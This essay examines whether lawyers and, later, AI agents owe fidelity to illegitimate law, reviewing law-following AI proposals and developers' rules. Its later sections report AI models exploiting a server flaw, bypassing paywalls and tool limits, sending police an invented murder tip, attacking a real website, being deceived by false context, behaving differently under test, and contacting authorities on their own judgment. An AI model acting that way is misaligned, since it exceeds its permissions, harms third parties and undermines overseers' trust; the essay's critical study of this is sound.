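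Ellmann thinks an anti-Nazi judge in Germany might have had to decide differently. The judge could occasionally have saved a man's life by finding that he was not Jewish, but the same reasoning might have condemned the next defendant, whose case did not fit it.

### Whether advocates should have resigned too

Some of Wacks's critics objected that if judges had to resign because they lent the system legitimacy, advocates and law professors had to leave as well. Dugard saw no clear moral distinction between the three groups. Wacks found it easy to distinguish state officials from other participants in a legal system, but he said little about why.

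The case of Andrew Zondo suggests a reason. In 1985 Zondo, a nineteen-year-old member of the African National Congress, killed five people with a mine he planted in a shopping centre. Ramon Leon, a liberal judge on South Africa's most liberal court, could have given him a lighter sentence because of his youth, but sentenced him to death. A defence lawyer in the same courtroom could plead for Zondo's life and never had to sentence him to death. Dyzenhaus writes more generally that liberal judges often had to let the injustice of the law speak through them.

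Defence lawyers are also harder to replace than judges. If a liberal judge resigned, the government would appoint another, but if a defence lawyer left, her client might have nobody. Her role is more to help people harmed by the legal system than to administer it, though if she regularly takes part in its trials, she may help to keep it going.

In *Volume FOUR Chapter FOUR* of its report, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission says that advocates, attorneys, academics and prosecutors played crucial supporting roles in enforcing the law, more often with unjust results than just ones. A prosecutor under the pass laws was an official who asked for convictions, so Wacks's argument applies to him almost as strongly as to a judge. It applies much less to a lawyer who defended the accused.

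### Open disobedience

A lawyer can also break the law publicly and accept the penalty, or help a client do so. Amaker's help to King stayed within the professional rules because he explained the consequences and left the choice to his clients. Wendel accepts that lawyers may give this kind of help. Ellmann suggests that a judge could go further by announcing that she refuses to apply a statute and leaving the authorities to decide whether to remove her.

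Open disobedience lets other people judge whether the lawbreaker was right. It also needs an audience that can be persuaded. Markovits describes civil disobedience as breaking a law in order to reform it, out of respect for the legal system as a whole. If the duty of fidelity has lapsed for the whole system, that respect is no longer a reason to disobey openly. The remaining reasons are that the people watching might be persuaded and that the lawyer might be wrong.

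Bram Fischer, a leading Johannesburg advocate and a secret leader of the banned Communist Party, tried to reach such an audience. In 1964 the government charged him under its anti-communist law. A court let him go to London on bail to argue a case, and he came back to stand trial. In January 1965 he disappeared. He left the court a letter saying that he meant no disrespect, that he had a duty to oppose apartheid by every means he had, and that he hoped other white South Africans would think about why he had gone. Two days later the Johannesburg Bar began proceedings to strike him off the roll for dishonesty, and it succeeded. The police caught him after nearly a year, and he spent almost all the rest of his life in prison. In 1997 the Bar acknowledged that it had done him "a grave injustice" and apologised to his family.

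The apology was right about Fischer's character, but by going underground he broke his word to a court, and the next political defendant who asked for bail on his own word may have found it harder to get. Mandela had advised Fischer not to go underground, because he thought Fischer served the struggle best in the courtroom. In his open letter, Fischer at least tried to explain himself to the people he had let down.

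Fischer had also broken the law less openly. While leading the defence at the trial that sent Mandela to prison for life, he used his position to carry exhibits, including maps of possible sabotage targets, to the new commanders of the ANC's armed wing. Even if the armed struggle was justified, this differed from the letter because it put other political prisoners' private meetings with their lawyers at risk. If the police had caught Fischer with the maps, they would have had a good excuse to stop those meetings.

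### Secrecy

Wendel accepts open disobedience but almost always rejects secret disobedience, because nobody can hold a secret lawbreaker to account. Simon agrees that secrecy is a disadvantage but thinks other considerations can outweigh it. Openness would sometimes defeat the purpose of the act, as it would have in the New York divorce cases, or expose people to unjust retaliation. He notes that Wendel quotes Martin Luther King's advice to break unjust laws "openly" but leaves out the statement in the same letter that an unjust law is no law. If that is true, Simon argues, fidelity to law does not require any respect for an unjust law, including the respect shown by breaking it openly.

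The two views lead to the same answer in Nazi Germany. Suppose a lawyer can save a client from deportation only by filing a forged baptism certificate, and the client will die if she announces the forgery. Wendel believes the presumption in favour of law fails in such a society, so he has no reason to insist on openness, and Simon would say the client's life outweighs the secrecy. Ellmann reaches the same conclusion about judges who lied to save Jews. He reasons that if conditions in Nazi Germany justified killing to end them, it is hard to say they could never justify lying.

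The case is harder where most of the country's institutions still work. Suppose that in Mississippi in 1955 a Black client has seen a sheriff's deputy commit murder and is hiding at his cousin's house. The county judge asks the client's lawyer where he is. The lawyer knows that the judge told the deputy where two earlier witnesses were hiding, and both are dead. If she openly refuses to answer, the deputy will realise that the client is still nearby and search his relatives' houses. If she says he has left for Chicago, the deputy will stop looking.

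Wendel's approach makes this harder than it should be. He judges societies as a whole, so if the United States was tolerably fair in 1955, the presumption against lying to a court still applied. He could say that saving a life outweighed that presumption, but then the lawyer would have wronged the judge and should make amends to him, which is absurd if the judge was helping to kill witnesses. More plausibly, her duty of candour to this judge had lapsed, though she still owed the truth to an honest judge in the next county.

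Simon would let her lie, and he is right, but he describes secrecy as a cost without saying who bears it. The judge has no complaint, but the people who might have corrected her if she was mistaken do, for example if the judge was innocent and her client had committed the murder himself. Their claim survives the lapse because it doesn't depend on the court's legitimacy. She should therefore have evidence as strong as the two earlier deaths before she lies, and she should tell someone she trusts outside the county, such as another civil rights lawyer. Once the client is safe, she should be willing to say publicly what she did. She also has to choose the lie carefully, because giving the judge a real address in Chicago may send the deputy's friends to whoever lives there.

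## What proposals for law-following AI say about illegitimate law

The lawyer in Mississippi could lie to the county judge because she had good evidence that he was helping to kill witnesses. An AI agent, a system that carries out whole tasks on a computer by itself, would probably refuse to tell the same lie if it were built to follow the law. Some legal scholars want governments to require agents to obey the law. Like Wendel, they argue partly from the fairness of the procedures that make law, so they also need to explain what an agent should do where those procedures are unfair.

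### Refusing illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, is the best-known proposal. It describes an AI agent that is loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but refuses to break the law for them. The paper contrasts this agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

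O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments, and they illustrate why with a story set in 2032. A president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human officer would have had a duty to disobey that order, and might also have feared prison. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to go along. Agents that obeyed every order would remove this obstacle. They therefore want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive work, such as running a prison, and to use only those that reliably follow the law.

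Law-following AI would restore only part of the protection that human refusal provides, because people sometimes refuse legal orders too. A law-following agent in a Hungarian ministry in 2011 would have refused to falsify an election result, but it would have had no legal reason to refuse to draw Fidesz's new electoral districts, since parliament had the power to set them. Fidelity to law would likewise have given a lawyer no reason to refuse that work.

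### Law or the developer's values

Developers could instead train agents to act on moral values, an approach called value-alignment. O'Keefe and colleagues object that the people who choose the values have no mandate to do so. In early 2024, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers when users asked for German soldiers from 1943, and it refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races. Many people concluded that Google's employees had built their politics into Gemini. O'Keefe and colleagues think that people of any political view should be uneasy when such a small group sets the values. They argue that law in a republic has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values", because elected representatives make it and independent courts review it.

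Wasserstrom feared an oligarchy of lawyers for much the same reason. His objection is stronger against engineers, because a client whose lawyer refuses to act can look for another, while one company's rules may govern millions of conversations at once.

The proposal also gives practical reasons to prefer law. People agree on where to find the law, legal rules are usually clearer than moral ones, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. All of this could also be true of the colonel's decrees, but they lack the legitimacy of parliament's statutes. So in his country, the case for preferring law to a developer's values loses its most important premise. This doesn't give the developer a right to govern there, but a company whose agents refuse to carry out evictions for the colonel is not overriding any voters.

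O'Keefe and colleagues limit their claim about legitimacy to republics, and almost all their examples come from the United States. In a footnote, they quote the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra to show that obedience to a principal is not enough. She warned that Kim Jong-un could use perfectly obedient AI to watch and crush dissidents. But an agent that also obeyed North Korean law would hardly be safer for a dissident, since that law favors Kim.

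Proposals for law-following AI accept that law can require immoral acts, and give the example of taxes that fund a programme the taxpayer thinks is wrong. They also say that law need not be the only constraint on an agent, and that agents may reason about morality. A designer could therefore give an agent further grounds for refusing without contradicting the proposals. They leave open when those grounds should override the law.

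### Which law, and who chooses it

The proposal does not require agents to obey every law. O'Keefe and colleagues think avoiding jaywalking matters far less than obeying the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence). They leave the exact list of laws agents should obey to later research, and add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

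A short list of laws for AI agents to follow would exclude much illegitimate law. Rules against murder, theft and fraud differ little between democracies and dictatorships, and are the kind Greenawalt thought people should keep obeying after a coup. An agent that followed only these rules would have refused to kill for the Gestapo and would not have been bound by South Africa's pass laws. Constitutional law would be riskier to include, because a government like Orbán's can rewrite it. O'Keefe and colleagues want a legal requirement, so lawmakers would ultimately decide what is on the list, which is reassuring only if those lawmakers are legitimate.

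Somebody also has to decide which country's law an AI system should follow. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on using law to guide AI systems. They consider the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. They ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose among these, but do not answer.

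Suppose an editor in the small country with the press law asks an agent on a German server to publish an unlicensed newspaper. The agent must refuse if it follows the law of the editor's country, but it may help if it follows German law. If agents instead always followed the law of the country where their developer is based, a shopkeeper in Nairobi who used an American agent would be subject to rules made by a Congress she could not vote for.

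After choosing a country, the agent still has to interpret its law. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss having it predict what a court would decide, but they would not let it count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. They compare this with American federal courts, which sometimes have to predict how a state's highest court would rule on state law. A federal judge making that prediction is not allowed to reason that the deciding state judge takes bribes. The agent would therefore predict what a court would do if it behaved properly.

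That works less well for a captured court than for a bribed judge. The judges Fidesz chose for the Constitutional Court held their posts lawfully, and an agent that predicted their rulings accurately would have spread the effects of the capture. O'Keefe and colleagues also fear that a single trial judge could change the behaviour of every agent in the country with one ruling. They suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country, which protects against one eccentric judge but not against a government that has appointed most of the country's judges.

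### What the law forbids and what it commands

An obvious objection to law-following AI is that a strictly obedient system would have served the Nazi state. That depends partly on whether the law in question forbade an action or commanded it.

The Nazi government killed tens of thousands of disabled patients without passing any law permitting it. In October 1939 Hitler signed a secret letter, backdated to 1 September, that let doctors kill patients they judged incurable. Murder was still a crime under the penal code. Lothar Kreyssig, a judge in Brandenburg and the legal guardian of some of the patients, protested to the justice ministry in 1940 and accused the official running the programme of murder. The minister showed him Hitler's letter, but Kreyssig would not accept that it made the killings lawful, and the ministry forced him out. An AI agent scheduling buses to the killing centres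 would have had the same reason to stop if it refused to do anything the law forbade. But many German lawyers believed that Hitler's will was law, so the agent would have stopped only if its designers had taught it otherwise.

In November 1941 the government did use law. A decree took German citizenship from Jews living abroad, including many the government had deported, and gave their property to the state. The decree also required anyone holding such property to report it and made failing to do so a crime.

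Suppose a bank used an agent to manage its accounts, and the manager wanted to protect a deported customer by saying nothing. If the agent did whatever the law commanded, it would report the account against the manager's wishes. If it treated law only as a limit on what it would do for the bank, it could refuse to help with a false statement and still not report the account. The objection therefore applies mainly to an agent that does whatever the law commands, because neither a decent principal nor the agent's other values could stop it.

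An agent that only refuses illegal orders would not be safe everywhere either. In the tax office that collected the property, the principal was the state and the seizure order was lawful, so the agent would need another reason to refuse. The agent would also refuse to forge papers for a Jewish family trying to escape. Refusing is better than denouncing the family, and it would leave them no worse off than if the agent had never existed. But if agents had replaced most clerks and printers, the family might have nobody else to ask.

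The 2025 proposal is less clear on this point than its summary suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues usually describe a law-following agent as one that refuses illegal actions. But they define breaking the law to include failing to act when the law imposes a duty, and by that definition the silent agent in the bank breaks the law. They also want the law to treat agents as "legal actors" that bear duties directly but don't necessarily have any rights. A human clerk could have resigned from the bank before the report was due, but an agent might have no way to escape a duty that came from a statute rather than from its job.

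A better rule would have the agent follow legal commands to act only where the law making them meets the legitimacy conditions, and treat prohibitions on serious harm as binding everywhere. A designer could also avoid the problem by treating law as a reason to refuse an act but never as a reason to perform one, but this would give up too much in a working democracy, where the law also commands people to pay tax and to hand over evidence that hurts their case.

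### Laws too unjust to follow

Kolt and colleagues ask whether AI systems should follow unjust laws, and answer that a well-aligned system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that reflect or worsen inequality, such as a tax that mostly harms a minority without the political power to change it. They fear that if AI systems chose which laws to follow, the law would become less certain and less equal, and the rule of law would erode over time. Wendel has a similar fear about lawyers.

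Their clear cases depend on what a law does to people, as Radbruch's formula did. The tax example is closer to the legitimacy conditions, because they are troubled partly by the minority's inability to get the law changed. They also base the whole approach on rules made by legitimate institutions, and say that people expect AI systems to follow the law provided such institutions made it. But they do not work out what an agent owes to a harmless law from an illegitimate government, like the small country's contract law. They also do not ask whether a law that excludes some people can still bind an agent in its dealings with others.

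One proposed fallback is international human rights law, which would supply some of the legitimacy conditions. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to vote in genuine elections with universal and equal suffrage. South Africa's parliament under apartheid would have failed that test. But the article protects only citizens, so a government could get around it by stripping people of citizenship, as South Africa did through its homelands policy. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it, so an AI agent working there would need a reason to apply it anyway. The treaty also does not specify which of a government's other laws lose their claim to respect when it denies people the vote.

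Both groups borrow Hart's idea that people can take an "internal point of view" towards law, using its rules as standards for their own conduct rather than merely trying to avoid punishment. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents could behave as if they had this attitude, and they quote a definition on which accepting rules does not imply thinking them morally legitimate. Such an agent could accept the colonel's decrees as readily as parliament's statutes. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI system's acceptance of law could instead depend on recognising that legal institutions and procedures are legitimate. This is much closer to Wendel's argument, since the system would have a reason to stop accepting the law when the procedures failed, but it would also have to judge the procedures for itself.

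### Law that machines write and enforce

AI agents may also change the law's legitimacy. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that they will increasingly write, interpret and enforce law, and that this will challenge theories that base law's legitimacy on its human origins. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed a water-meter law that ChatGPT had written.

Under the five requirements drawn from Wendel's argument, who drafts a law matters much less than who can oppose it. Civil servants and lobbyists have always written bills for politicians, and the councillors in Porto Alegre could read the text and vote it down. Problems arise when agents make rules faster than people can object to them, or for reasons nobody can follow. Kolt also describes an agent that weakens the rules on cryptocurrency because they restrict its own transactions. This would be unusually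 direct capture, because the agent could change the rules itself, whereas Disney had to persuade Congress.

Kolt's worry about enforcement bears more closely on unjust law. Officials today discover only some violations. Agents might discover nearly all of them, which could make civil disobedience impossible and lead to people being punished before they had a chance to challenge a law in court. Law-following agents could have a similar effect by refusing to help. An agent that counted court orders as law would have stopped printing leaflets for Martin Luther King's march in Birmingham as soon as the judge banned the march. King's lawyer, by contrast, explained the risk and left the decision to the marchers. Protest is one way that people who lost a vote, or never had one, try to change the law, so an agent that never helps with unlawful protest makes an unfair procedure harder to correct.

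More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of them worried that agents would apply rules more strictly than legislators had intended, for example in data protection. It concludes that there are many laws agents probably should not follow perfectly. It also repeats the argument that democratic law is more legitimate than moral principles from outside the law, but it doesn't discuss undemocratic law.

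### What developers' rules say about legitimacy

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. The February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, requires models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions. Later versions also list harms that the models should never help cause, including genocide, torture, persecution and mass surveillance, and state that OpenAI will not let people use its models to erode participation in civic life. These limits apply regardless of local law, so the Model Spec addresses the worst laws by their content, but it has no test of whether a government is legitimate.

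Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's judgment. It says Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, which normally includes following the law, but it treats conscience as a backstop in case the law permits something catastrophic or changes for the worse. It also says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares this refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

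Unlike the Model Spec, the constitution gives criteria for legitimacy. Claude should ask whether people are gaining or using power through a process widely recognised as fair, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of legal and constitutional limits. It should also ask whether the power remains subject to real checks, so that others can later contest or undo it, and whether those involved are acting openly.

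These questions overlap a good deal with the conditions in Wendel's argument. Openness resembles the requirement that rules be public, and the chance to undo a decision resembles the defeated minority's chance to change the law. Asking about process in Hungary after 2010 would have produced an unclear answer, since Fidesz mostly followed the rules. But asking whether its decisions could be undone would have revealed what it had entrenched.

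The criteria work less well for apartheid, because they don't require that everyone subject to the law have a say in making it. Among white voters, South Africa's elections were open and competitive. Claude would have to realise that a process is not "widely" recognised as fair if most of the population has no vote. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's original 2023 constitution took some principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but that the revised version does not. That declaration calls for elections by universal and equal suffrage, which the newer criteria don't require.

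The constitution's criteria also concern power rather than particular laws. They would help Claude decide whether to draft a plan for packing a court. They would be less useful if an official asked it to fill in an eviction order under the Group Areas Act, because parliament passed that Act using power it already held. Claude would have to refuse because of the harm to the family being evicted, which the constitution allows it to do.

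Anthropic's document is open to the objection that O'Keefe and colleagues make to value-alignment. Kolt points out that five company employees and several Claude models wrote it, and the people whose conversations it governs had no vote on it. Anthropic bases its claim to the final say over Claude on current laws and norms, which it says make it responsible for overseeing the model, and not on being wiser than other people. The company's authority therefore depends partly on law, and a captured legislature could lawfully transfer that responsibility to a ministry. Claude would then have to decide whether to accept the ministry's control as legally required or resist it as an illegitimate seizure of power.

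## Whether a deployed AI agent can check the conditions

To judge whether a ministry had seized control of it illegitimately, Claude would need to find out how the ministry got that control. A lawyer can take months to answer such a question, ask colleagues, and draw on years of living under the government concerned. An AI agent in the middle of a task may have only a few seconds, the documents its user gave it, and what it learned in training.

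Suppose a council uses an AI agent to administer housing benefit. A statute has ended the benefit for everyone under twenty-five, and an officer tells the agent to stop paying a nineteen-year-old. The agent first checks whether the statute meets the legitimacy conditions.

### What the agent could find out

An agent with web access can partly check whether opponents had a hearing, because parliaments publish the dates of bills, transcripts of debates and replies to consultations. It could read them all in a minute or two. But the record comes from the parliament whose conduct is in question. A ministry can publish a reply to every objection without having considered any of them, and the record doesn't include people who were afraid to object.

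The rules on who may vote are easy to look up, but they can mislead. An agent reading Mississippi's constitution in 1950 would have found a poll tax and a literacy test for voters but no mention of race in the voting rules. To see that Black residents were being kept from voting, it would have needed to know how many were registered, and it would have needed a reason to check. South Africa's official statistics later left out the homelands that the government had declared independent, so an agent relying on them would have undercounted the people without a vote.

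The agent has better evidence on whether the statute is public and stable, because it is applying the text, but its information may be out of date. A model whose training data ended in March 2026 would be wrong about who governs Hungary, and one whose data ended in June would not know about the July amendment to the constitution. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems regularly updated legal databases to consult during a task, so that they apply the right country's law. Such a database could also show when a statute last changed, but not whether the people who changed it had won a fair election.

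The agent may be better able than any lawyer to check whether officials apply the rule they announced. If benefits officers keep paying the children of party members, proving it requires comparing thousands of files that outsiders never see. The council's agent handles those files and might find the pattern in an afternoon. But it would need permission to read them for that purpose, and a file about someone's rent is unlikely to include her father's party membership.

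The agent can also look up what majority a repeal would need, when the judges' terms end and how many voters live in each district. It is harder to tell what these facts show together. Scheppele thought in 2022 that Orbán could stay in power indefinitely, and an agent that had read all her work would probably have agreed with her.

An agent can usually establish whether there was an election, and people of any party will accept the answer. People often disagree about whether the election was fair, and more searching will not settle that. American legal experts still disagree about their own country, even though they agree fairly well about imaginary ones.

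Other facts concern only the case at hand, such as whether the court order that a user has uploaded is genuine. The law professor Eugene Volokh has documented dozens of forged court orders that people sent to Google to get unwelcome pages out of its search results. An agent could compare an order with the court's public list of cases, if the court has one and the case is not sealed. But the lawyer in Mississippi knew from working there that the county judge was telling a deputy where witnesses were hiding, which no list of cases would have shown.

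### False context

Users tell an agent much of what it knows about a case, and some users lie. A landlord who wants to evict a family without notice could say that a junta wrote the tenancy law, and attach a convincing news report. An agent with web access can find out whether there is a junta, but it can't easily test a claim that the local judge takes bribes.

Lies of this kind have already worked. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, after telling it that it worked for a security firm carrying out defensive tests. The lie gave Claude reason to think that a normally illegal act was lawful in this case. A user who persuades an agent that the law itself is illegitimate gives it a reason to disregard the law in far more cases.

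An agent may also rely on a falsehood that nobody meant to tell it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude models in a set of security evaluations were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models' conduct might have been harmless if they had been in a simulation, since attacking a simulated website wrongs nobody.

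Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Although the experiment did not involve claims about governments, it suggests that a short false statement can change how an agent treats a restriction.

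When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it similarly warned that a model intervening on ethical grounds could go wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information, BGR reported. Such information could lead an agent to see a failure of legitimacy that isn't there, but it could also hide a real one. A government ministry running its own agents could fill their instructions with accounts of fair elections and let them read only official websites.

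### Legal skill and political judgment

Models have become good at applying legal rules. O'Keefe and colleagues report that in LegalBench, a set of tests from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, though the models in the study recalled the rules only 59.2 per cent of the time. Kolt cites more recent experiments that put models in a judge's position. In *Silicon Formalism*, from February 2026, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, compared with 52 per cent of the time for the judges.

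*Judge AI* (2025), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, tested the older model GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o followed the precedent and was hardly affected by sympathy, whereas sympathy swayed the judges and precedent hardly did.

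Wendel might approve of a lawyer like GPT-5, at least in a working democracy, but the colonel would approve of it too. None of these experiments tested whether a model can judge if a lawmaker deserves respect. Skill at applying a rule is no evidence of that ability and may even hinder it. A judge who feels uneasy about the person in front of him sometimes has a bad reason, but he may also have noticed that the statute burdens only people who had no say in it.

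Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found that models' interpretations of legal language changed with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Newer models may be more consistent. Still, judging whether a statute had a "fair" hearing leaves more room for such effects than interpreting a word in an insurance policy.

People also tend to see a political slant in models' answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to rate the answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats, on average, saw most of the models as leaning left. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The study measured how readers perceived the answers, not whether the answers were wrong. Perception still matters here, because a Republican who loses a benefit after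 an agent judges a state's electoral map unfair may suspect that the agent's training biased the decision.

A model's moral judgements can depend on the language it is used in as well as on its developer. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe controversial figures from recent history in English and in Chinese. The same model's moral assessments differed between the two languages, and Western models differed from non-Western ones about people involved in geopolitical conflicts. Two clerks in the same office might therefore get different verdicts on a government because they typed in different languages. Where a government controls the press, much of a model's training text in that country's language will also have come from newspapers that could not criticise the law in question.

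To train out these leanings, a developer would have to decide what counts as an unbiased verdict on a disputed election, and it may have its own interests in the outcome, since legislatures regulate AI companies.

### How agents treat a restriction

How AI agents behave under undisputed restrictions is some evidence of how they might use a power to disregard bad law. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or a fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool.

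Two of the cases show how this happened. In one, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis and could not reach it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 was producing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out forms. The model came across a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip.

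Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop, which is close to the opposite of fidelity to law. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Claude thought the restrictions unjust; it was trying to complete its tasks. If developers also let agents set aside illegitimate law, an agent under the same pressure could get around a rule by finding it illegitimate. It would have a motive to do so, much as a polluter's lawyer has a motive to find that industry got no proper hearing.

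The cases don't show how often this happens, because Anthropic was looking for unintended actions and doesn't count the times Claude stopped as it should. The company says the real-world impact was minimal and Haiku seems to have been writing example content for its task rather than trying to mislead anyone.

Checking legitimacy might itself lead an agent to break rules. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation*, reports that Claude obtained a token to query a dashboard of vote totals that the state of Georgia normally sells for a fee. An agent would want vote totals if it had to decide whether an election was fair. In response to this and other cases, Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. Doing the same with deployed agents would make them safer, but they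 could no longer look up whether a government had fallen the week before.

### A million tasks

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false findings of illegitimacy. In an invented example, agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) fall under illegitimate law. The check detects 95 per cent of these, which gives 950 correct findings. It also wrongly reports illegitimate law in 2 per cent of the other 999,000 tasks, which gives 19,980 false findings. Only about 1 in 22 of the 20,930 findings is correct.

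In general, if p is the share of tasks under illegitimate law, d the detection rate and f the rate of false alarms, the share of findings that are right is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The same check does far better in a country where half the law is illegitimate.

| | 0.1% of tasks under illegitimate law | 50% of tasks under illegitimate law |
|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 950 | 475,000 |
| False findings | 19,980 | 10,000 |
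| Share of findings that are right | 4.5% | 97.9% |
| Illegitimate cases missed | 50 | 25,000 |

In the first country, the check would need a false-alarm rate below about 1 in 1,000 for even half of its alarms to be correct. It is hard to imagine any method achieving that on a question on which federal judges disagree.

The second column is probably too optimistic, because a government that makes so much illegitimate law usually controls the newspapers as well. If detection fell to 50 per cent there, the agent would still be right about 96 per cent of the time when it found a problem. But it would find no problem in 740,000 tasks, and about a third of those would fall under illegitimate law. An agent in such a country could therefore be fairly confident when it found a problem, but not when it found none.

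An agent could sensibly treat the same warning sign more seriously in Minsk than in Oslo, which would remove many false alarms. But somebody has to supply its starting estimate of how likely each country is to meet the legitimacy conditions, and for Hungary in 2014 or the United States today, that estimate depends on the same contested judgment the agent is trying to make.

The detection rates are also uncertain. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) fears the reverse, that agents will learn to appear law-abiding in tests and behave differently once oversight weakens. Hsu and Arnesen's results are somewhat reassuring about the six models they studied, but in either case a developer that measured 95 and 2 per cent in its laboratory might get quite different figures in a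 council office.

The calculation also leaves out how errors cluster. Human lawyers who misjudge a statute mostly do so separately, and opposing counsel corrects some of their errors. Copies of one model share their training, so if one copy wrongly concludes that a captured committee wrote the housing statute, the others may well conclude the same. The 19,980 false findings might then all fall in a single month and concern young people who were entitled to a decision under a valid law. Asking a second copy would add little evidence. A model from another company would be a better check, though it was probably trained on many of the same websites.

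Haiku sent its mistaken tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). If agents carried out a million tasks a day with the error rates above, they would make more than 1.4 million false findings in that time.

### Who answers for the verdict

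A higher court can reverse a judge who wrongly strikes down a statute, and a lawyer who wrongly treats a statute as void can lose her licence. An AI agent has no licence, and the people whose cases it decides did not choose it. Wasserstrom's worry about an oligarchy of lawyers applies to the company that trained the agent, although that company can at least be sued.

People noticed this problem in 2025, when an Anthropic researcher said Claude Opus 4 might contact the authorities or lock users out of their systems if it detected serious wrongdoing. VentureBeat reported that Ben Hyak, a software entrepreneur, called the behaviour illegal and said he would never give the model access to his computer. An essay published by O'Reilly argued that the real danger was false positives harming people who were merely curious. Both objections are to a machine acting against someone on its own judgment,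 and they would hold even if that judgment were usually right.

However, nobody needs public authority merely to decline to help. A printer may turn down a leaflet without showing that he speaks for the community. The same seems true of the council's agent when it leaves a payment order unsigned and says so. But if every council uses the same model, and no clerk still knows how to process the orders by hand, the agent's refusal has the same effect as repealing the statute. How much standing an agent needs therefore depends partly on whether people can still do the job without it.

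### Four designs

In the simplest design, the agent does no checking. It follows the law and its developer's fixed limits on serious harm, and leaves questions of legitimacy to people. In the first country, this removes all 19,980 false findings, along with 950 correct ones, and no user can persuade the agent to disobey a law by inventing a junta. Responsibility stays with the officer who gave the order. The loss is also smaller than 950 suggests, since limits on harm such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec already rule out helping with persecution, whoever enacted it. But the design misses cruel but ordinary laws like the colonel's housing decree, which is a large gap in a country with half a million such tasks.

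A developer could instead publish a list of laws that its agents will not help to enforce. People who know the country concerned could write it, critics could challenge it before it took effect, and the same rule would apply to every user. The list could include Hungary's old electoral law without including its law on used cars. Suppose it covered the laws behind 600 of the 1,000 illegitimate tasks and wrongly included laws behind 100 legitimate ones. It would miss 400 illegitimate tasks, but six in seven of the tasks it flagged would be illegitimate. The list could quickly become outdated, and would have needed revision the week Orbán lost. A government that found its statute on the list could also threaten to ban the product. The developer would be making a political judgment about other countries, although it would be doing so publicly.

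The best argument for letting the agent judge for itself is that it might recognise a coup from the evidence in front of it and refuse in time. On the colonel's first morning in power, no list mentions him yet, the officials who could amend one may be under arrest, and his orders are already reaching the agents that run the payroll and the prisons. Models already read statutes faster than any lawyer, and their judgment of institutions may improve as their legal reasoning has. But Hernandez Delgado points out that an agent that follows only the letter of the law will find loopholes, while one that follows its spirit needs moral judgment to know what the spirit is. O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped that law would spare agents most such judgment, but assessing a law's legitimacy requires more of it than reading a statute does.

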